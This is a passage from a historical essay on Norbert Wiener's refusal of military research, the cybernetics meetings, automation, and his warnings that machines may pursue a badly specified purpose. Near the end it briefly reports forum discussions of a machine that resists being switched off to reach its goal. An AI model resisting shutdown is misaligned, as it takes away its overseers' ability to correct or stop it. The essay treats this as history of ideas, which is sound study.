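By Wiener's account, Aiken agreed but crossed out his name on the printed programmes, including the press copies. Reporters asked whether this was connected to the *Atlantic* letter, and Wiener said it was. Aiken then suspected a plot to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal. Wiener blamed the publicity entirely on the crossed-out name. This seems too generous to himself, because he had just attacked military science in a national magazine and his withdrawal would have been news however Aiken handled it.

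Reports from the time fit the outline of his story. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), a journal's account signed "S. H. C.", gives the programme for 7 to 10 January and a list of the people who registered. Wiener appears in neither, and the "J. R. Weiner" on the list was an engineer from Raytheon. Alan Turing came from England, and Claude Shannon, Julian Bigelow and journalists from *Time*, *Newsweek* and the *New York Herald Tribune* also attended. Wiener had reason to call it a military meeting. Harvard was showing a new calculator it was building for the Navy's proving ground, one speaker discussed firing tables, and an appendix to the account lists a computer the Navy was paying MIT to build to simulate the flight of guided missiles.

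The *Harvard Crimson*'s story of 8 January, *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, mentions that sickness kept two speakers away on the first day. One was Harvard's president, James Conant. The *Crimson* did not name the other, but it was probably not Wiener, who had withdrawn beforehand and gave the reporters a different reason.

### Support and criticism

The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a two-part column for the Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action*, called the letter the credo of "an honest and courageous man" but thought that most scientists were enjoying their new prestige and higher salaries. Both were partly right. Triclot points out that Wiener's opposition to the arms race was close to that of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project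 had set up. Far fewer scientists shared his view that an inventor is responsible for what other people do with his invention.

Albert Einstein supported Wiener publicly in January 1947. He told a news agency that he greatly admired Wiener's attitude and that refusing to cooperate in military matters should be a moral principle for all true scientists. He thought it would contribute much to security if all prominent scientists refused. A general refusal would leave a weapons programme without staff, whereas a single refusal only denies it a copy of a report. But Einstein's reasoning depends on scientists in rival countries refusing as well, and he had no way of arranging that.

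Louis Ridenour, a physicist from MIT's wartime radar laboratory, defended military support for science that year. There was a good case for it, since no civilian agency yet existed to replace the services' money, Navy contracts often left professors considerable freedom, and the country might need new weapons again. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* took up the question in August 1947, Wiener answered that the armed services were not "fit almoners" (distributors of charity) for science. This went further than his January letter, in which he had objected to weapons and secrecy but had not mentioned who paid for research.

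In November 1948 the *Bulletin* published Wiener's review of his stand, "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years". He had not changed his mind. He wrote that the independent scientist was becoming "a morally irresponsible stooge in a science-factory" even faster than he had expected. He still saw no reason to give his results to an army officer or a company's scientist if he thought they would misuse them. He also argued that putting administrators in charge of people who ought to think for themselves would ruin the quality of the research.

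That last claim is open to doubt. In 1947, Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a tiny shift in the energy levels of hydrogen at a Columbia University laboratory funded by military contracts, and Lamb later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Wiener's point about how scientists learn to work was perhaps stronger. According to Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he told an audience at Wabash College in Indiana that the rush to build radar and the atomic bomb had swept up many young men who were not yet ready to work independently.

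### Fenwick's objections

Fenwick made the most searching criticism. He admired Wiener but thought his position was inconsistent. He argued that nobody can tell which new results will be useful in a future war, so a scientist who wants to keep useful information from the military would have to suppress them all. Wiener's own career illustrates the difficulty, since his prediction theory drew on pure mathematics he had published years before anyone thought of using it to aim a gun.

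Wiener came to accept much of this. According to his memoir, he considered suppressing his work on automatic control but decided that his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". If he kept quiet, other people would publish the same things, perhaps with less attention to the dangers. Kolmogorov's parallel work on prediction is good evidence for this. Wiener therefore chose to give the new technology as much publicity as he could. He had already taken this view in *Cybernetics*, in the pages reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. Triclot sees a contradiction here, because if inventions come from a whole society, it is hard to say what any single inventor is responsible for. Publicity is a partial answer, since a person who may be unable to prevent an invention can still warn people about it.

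Fenwick also asked how anyone could object to killing civilians with missiles but accept killing them by ordinary area bombing. This was a little unfair, since Wiener had written of "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples" in general and had not defended area bombing. In the memoir he agreed that for the people killed there was very little difference between an atomic bomb and a conventional air raid. He thought the two differed in their consequences for everyone else, because mass killing now took so few resources that a small group could order it.

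Fenwick was right that Wiener had blamed scientists too little. Wiener had warned of the "tragic insolence" of the military mind, but scientists, including Einstein, had brought the idea of an atomic bomb to the government. Wiener spread the blame more widely in the memoir. He sensed "the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round" behind the decision to use the bomb, and he accused some scientific administrators of enjoying their new power.

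Fenwick's last objection was that one man's refusal could change very little. Research had become collective and expensive, and only big business or the government could pay for it. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war. Fenwick therefore called Wiener's refusal a "brave but utopian gesture" and thought that only socialism could free science from the military. Wiener had already conceded that his protest would have little practical effect when he called it a formality. But his choice was easier than most, because a mathematician can keep working with paper and a blackboard, while a nuclear physicist who refused the government's money in 1947 might have had no accelerator.

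### What Wiener did afterwards

In 1949 the Technology Press at MIT and Wiley published the wartime report as a book, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Strictly speaking, Wiener had kept his promise, which covered only future work, and publishing a theory for everyone differs from giving it privately to a missile designer. But anyone at Boeing could now buy the theory he had refused to send, and missile designers could use it.

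Cao argues that the book served the state by turning public attention from the atomic bomb to civilian uses of technology. But Cao also acknowledges that few non-specialists could read it, which makes the argument hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that engineers wanted the book because the same mathematics separates a telephone signal from noise.

Military agencies paid for most computer research, and Triclot describes how Wiener left that field to design artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. One of these was a glove meant to let deaf people feel speech as vibrations on their fingers. Triclot reads this turn towards medicine and the life sciences as an attempt to build a different kind of science, away from military control.

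Wiener's refusal did not end his ties to military funding. A personal recollection in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) says that he refused to work on government-funded projects, at an institute where contracts covered about half the running costs. This is more accurate than the New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, which overstates his refusal as a decision to have nothing more to do with government or industry. He remained a professor at the institute, and he and his colleagues developed the glove at its Research Laboratory of Electronics, which had a joint-service contract. He had told Aiken that he could not accept one military association and reject another, but in practice he did. He would not join a project with a military purpose, but he kept working in the military-funded laboratory, where he could choose his own research.

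## How concern about control technologies reached the cybernetics circle

Wiener's letter to the missile engineer appeared in January 1947, two months before the third Macy meeting. Von Neumann was then consulting for Los Alamos, so the members had reason to argue. Nobody can say whether they did, because the foundation published no proceedings for the first five meetings, from 1946 to 1948. McCulloch circulated a summary of the first three, and Mead took notes in a shorthand that nobody else could read. The account by the American Society for Cybernetics draws mainly on later books by Heims and by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, so a topic's absence from it is weak evidence that the members didn't discuss it.

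### Ethics and secrecy at the meetings

The philosopher F. S. C. Northrop raised ethics at the first meeting, in March 1946. He wanted the group to develop an ethical theory based on scientific principles and evidence. He sensed that the others were not interested, and rarely spoke at later meetings. Their apparent lack of interest doesn't show that they lacked moral views, since a physiologist can think a weapon is wrong without wanting a scientific theory of ethics. Many philosophers also doubt that facts alone can settle what people ought to do.

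Worry about machines came up later, and partly from outside. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained of inflated claims for cybernetics, after magazines such as *Time* had presented the group as leading a fusion of man and machine. In March 1951 the psychologist Alex Bavelas described his experiments on communication in small groups, and the discussion moved through game theory and extrasensory perception to people's anxiety about automatic machines. Wiener, who had written more on that subject than any other member, was absent. The society's summary does not record who was anxious or why.

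McCulloch opened the 1952 meeting with a complaint about the secrecy surrounding both von Neumann's and Bavelas's work. He was objecting to what the group had lost, and nothing in the account suggests that he questioned the work itself. Still, Wiener had attacked this kind of restriction in his letter.

Dupuy later sorted the discussions by topic, counting each presentation together with the debate that followed. He found 17 on whether a logical machine is a good model of both brain and computer, 11 on human and social communication, seven comparing organisms with machines, and seven on neurosis and mental illness. He also counted at most five on robots, four on information theory, two on "abnormal communication" and one on the theory of knowledge. He had no category for ethics. The count is a fair guide to what people came to present, but it can miss remarks made in passing. The 1951 exchange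 about automatic machines, for example, arose from a talk on small groups.

Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended after 1950. McCulloch's complaint is evidence that secrecy was one reason von Neumann stopped coming, and his government work was also growing. There is no comparable evidence for Wiener. He may have disliked his colleagues' military ties, but he had kept coming for three years after publishing his letter. He also quarrelled bitterly with McCulloch. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman date that break to late 1951, so it may explain why he never returned, but not why he missed the March 1951 meeting.

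### Publicity instead of suppression

Wiener addressed a much larger audience in *Cybernetics*, which he finished in November 1947 and published the next year. He called the moral position of the field's founders "to say the least, not very comfortable". He wrote that they could only hand their work over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They could not suppress it, and trying would leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He concluded that scientists should help a large public understand where the work was leading, and should keep their own research to fields such as physiology and psychology, far from war and exploitation.

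This differs from the case in the letter he had published ten months earlier, though the two seem to conflict. The letter concerned one report and one engineer, whose purpose Wiener knew. His refusal kept him out of that project and deprived the public of nothing it could have used. The book concerned a whole field that other people were already developing. His silence would not have stopped them, and it would have kept the public from seeing what was coming. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) interprets the turn to publicity in his memoir as a duty he felt, not merely an option. This reasoning supports publishing warnings more than publishing methods, though, because voters can use a warning about automatic weapons, while only engineers can use the mathematics for aiming them.

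### The automatic factory

The danger Wiener most wanted people to understand in 1948 was economic. A computer could take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells instead of typed numbers, and its output could drive motors and valves instead of a printer. With feedback from other instruments, it could correct its own work. Wiener thought industry could build an assembly line without workers if it made an effort like the one that had produced radar.

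Wiener compared such machines to slaves. A worker who competes with slave labour has to accept the same terms, because no employer will pay more for the same work. The steam shovel had already done this to people who dug for a living, and he expected computers to do it to people who made simple, routine decisions, in offices as well as factories. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He thought the answer was a society built on values other than buying and selling.

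Wiener first took this warning to one or two senior people in the C.I.O., the federation of American industrial unions. They were sympathetic, but thought that union officials, trained to handle wages and grievances, were unprepared for such a large question. In 1949 he wrote an article on the machine age for the *New York Times*, warning that if factories kept their present view of human beings, "we are in for an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The newspaper did not print it at the time, but Markoff (2013) later published parts of it there.

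In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. A large company had asked him for advice on automatic controls, and he did not want to help it sell workers "down the river". He offered to back Reuther whether the union chose to develop such machines for its members' benefit or to suppress the idea altogether. This seems inconsistent with *Cybernetics*, where he had called suppression impossible. Reuther was interested. According to Triclot, they corresponded for several years and considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but they never set it up.

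Wiener retold the argument for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the revised edition of 1954, he estimated that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, or less than five if a major war made labour scarce. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He added that he had since met business managers who took the danger seriously, and that he was less pessimistic than in 1950.

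Wiener's forecast was wrong for the period he gave. American unemployment averaged less than 7% in every year of the 1950s and 1960s. He had worked out which jobs machines could take but said little about the new jobs people might move into. His reasoning about wages still applies to anyone whose skill a machine can supply more cheaply.

### Social science as a remedy for conflict

Other members had a more hopeful programme. Lawrence Frank, a social scientist who had spent much of his career at foundations, wrote of society as a patient that needed treatment. He, Mead and Frank Fremont-Smith of the Macy Foundation supported the World Federation for Mental Health, founded in London in 1948. Its members believed that psychoanalysis and the social sciences could ease political tensions, much as medicine relieves illness. Triclot notes that many of the social scientists in the cybernetics group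 belonged to the federation and saw cybernetics as a valuable ally. Fremont-Smith told the 1949 meeting that communication across the sciences was perhaps the most urgent need of the era.

This programme did not require anyone to refuse military money. Mead was directing her Navy-funded study of foreign cultures in the same years, and could reasonably think that giving the Navy a better understanding of other countries would make it less likely to blunder into fighting them. Wiener's approach was instead to keep certain knowledge from the armed services.

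Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social problems. At the first Macy meeting he had claimed that his theories would be useful in economics and politics, but in *Cybernetics* he declined. His main reason was that prediction from past data requires a long record made under steady conditions, which societies do not have. For example, the Bessemer process made it cheap to produce steel in bulk, so an economist could learn little about the steel industry after it from earlier figures. Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor had the same limitation when a pilot changed course.

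He also pointed out that social scientists, unlike astronomers, disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market, for example, may upset the market. Even if the social sciences did produce reliable methods of control, he asked, who would keep them from the people most eager for power? He compared his friends to the mice in the fable who agree that someone should put a bell on the cat.

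These are good reasons to doubt precise social forecasts. They are weaker objections to the more modest hope that people trained to notice how threats provoke counter-threats might make fewer threats, because that hope doesn't depend on a long run of data. The Macy meetings offered limited encouragement. When McCulloch had to sum up what the members had agreed on over ten meetings, the most notable item was that they had "learned to know one another a bit better".

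### Game theory and governing machines

Wiener was harsher about the theory of games, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. The theory describes the best policy for players who each assume their opponents will also play as well as possible. It often gives a definite answer for two players with opposite interests, but three or more players can form coalitions, which may be unstable.

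Suppose three people must divide $100 by majority vote. Two of them agree to take $50 each. The third, who would get nothing, offers one of the pair $60 and keeps $40. The person now left out can make a better offer to one of those two, and so on without end. Wiener used this result in 1948 against the belief that free competition regulates itself. He argued that if the market is a game with many players, we should expect betrayal and instability. He also thought game theory's perfectly clever and ruthless player was "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts", because real markets contain fools as well as knaves, and the knaves profit by studying how the fools behave.

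The idea of applying such calculations to government came from Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on production and opinion, predict how people would probably react, and let the state outplay every other player. Dubarle suggested that the cyberneticians recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher, although their group already included the anthropologists Mead and Bateson and the philosopher Northrop.

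Wiener discussed the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that a small group would use a governing machine to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear that the machine itself would seize power, because the machines of the time were far too crude. By 1954 he thought that both sides in the Cold War already had something like a governing machine, made up of officials who treated policy as a game. His evidence was thin, and for the Soviet Union it consisted only of inferences from its conduct.

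The first edition was more openly political than the second. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint, Heims points out that in 1950 Wiener called the book a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. Wiener ended it with an attack on teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional investigations. Most of this was gone from the 1954 edition, which appeared at the height of the campaign against suspected communists. Heims thinks a publisher would naturally have wanted a different emphasis then, and that Wiener, busy with other work, agreed to the changes.

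### The monkey's paw

Wiener used a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs to explain what can go wrong when people hand over a decision. A soldier brings home from India a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes. His friend wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the friend's son works then arrives to report that machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost knocking at the door, and uses the last wish to send it away.

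The paw does exactly what the father asks. He wants money without losing his son, but doesn't say so because no sane person would think it necessary. A machine with a fixed rule for making decisions is literal in the same way. If its designer leaves out something that everybody takes for granted, nothing in the rule will account for it.

Wiener used the story in his unpublished article of 1949 and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* the following year. It is not in the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics*, but he added it to the second edition in 1961. His view of learning machines also changed. In the 1954 text, only machines that cannot learn are literal-minded, while a machine that learns is more like a genie from a bottle, free to make decisions its owner would reject. By 1961 he had decided that learning machines are literal-minded too, because even if they discover their own methods, they still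 pursue whatever their programmers have defined as winning.

### The purpose put into the machine

A program for playing checkers (draughts) had helped to change his mind. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it, and after ten to twenty hours of practice it could beat him. As Wiener described such programs, they score a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move:

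score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature and each w is its weight. Between games, the program reviews its record and changes the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning. The programmer chooses the features and the goal but not the final weights, and may not be able to foresee the moves they lead to.

Wiener (1960) drew the general lesson in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which he gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and then published in *Science*. He rejected the common claim that a machine could do no harm because its owner could always turn it off. The owner must first know that something is wrong, he argued, and a fast machine may finish before anyone has understood what it is doing. If people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one they really want.

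Wiener gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. If it makes 10,000 a day and sells 8,000, after six months its owner has about 360,000 unsold bottles and may be bankrupt. The example illustrates the problem of a badly chosen purpose but not the problem of speed, since the owner has time to notice the bottles piling up. Wiener's military example illustrates both problems. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules gave points for destroying enemy forces but took none away for losing one's own cities, the machine might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. In a real attack, people might have only minutes to notice the mistake.

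Samuel answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He accepted that machines might one day change those rules or design better machines, but only if someone had told them how.

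Samuel was right that a checkers program does not want anything, and Wiener had invited the reply by writing of machines coming to dominate people. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. If the programmer states the main intention badly, the intentions that Samuel said a machine derives from it are enough to cause the harm. Samuel's reply is therefore an argument against the idea of a rebellious machine, but it does not address the danger illustrated by the monkey's paw, that a machine may do what it was told instead of what was meant.

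Later writers on artificial intelligence have taken up this part of the argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes Wiener's sentence in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an early statement of the problem of giving machines the right objective. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes that the paper overlaps strongly with the forum's discussions of AI risk. Wiener worried that a machine's owner might not know when to switch it off. Some of the forum's discussions go further and consider a machine that resists being switched off because that would keep it from reaching its goal.

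Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, credits Wiener with warning of AI before the term existed, and quotes *Cybernetics* on a new power "for good and for evil". In context, that passage is about factories and jobs. Wiener's warning about purposes appears in his later writings.

### A different kind of science, or the wartime enemy again

Triclot sees a single political project behind all this work. In his reading, Wiener meant cybernetics as an alternative to militarised science, both in what it studied and in how scientists worked. Scientists from different fields would talk as equals, without an administrator dividing up the work and keeping each part secret from the others. This reading describes Wiener's own hopes well but fits the group less well, since von Neumann went on designing weapons and the chairman, McCulloch, moved to a laboratory with military funding.

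Peter Galison, in his interview with Najafi, is more suspicious of the ideas themselves. Wiener's general account of purpose began with an enemy pilot he could neither see nor question. Galison argues that people who borrow cybernetics also borrow some of this military way of thinking about an opponent. He doesn't claim that an idea's origin fixes its meaning permanently. He says the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, but that wearing one doesn't endorse the camps. He also grants that Bateson was trying to understand societies rather than sink ships.

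Galison's case is strongest for game theory, where the opponent is part of the mathematics, and Wiener criticised game theory for much the same reason. The case is weaker for feedback, which engineers were using in telephone amplifiers before the war. Wiener himself also distinguished between a scientist studying nature, who faces a "devil" of confusion that hides the rules but does not cheat, and a general, who faces one that bluffs.

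One of Wiener's machines fits neither reading neatly. With colleagues at MIT's electronics laboratory, he designed a three-wheeled cart, nicknamed the Moth, that steered towards light. When they turned up its feedback too far, it swung from side to side like the hand of a patient with a damaged cerebellum. They did not design it with an enemy or a weapon in mind, but the Army Medical Corps photographed it to help teach army neurologists about tremor.
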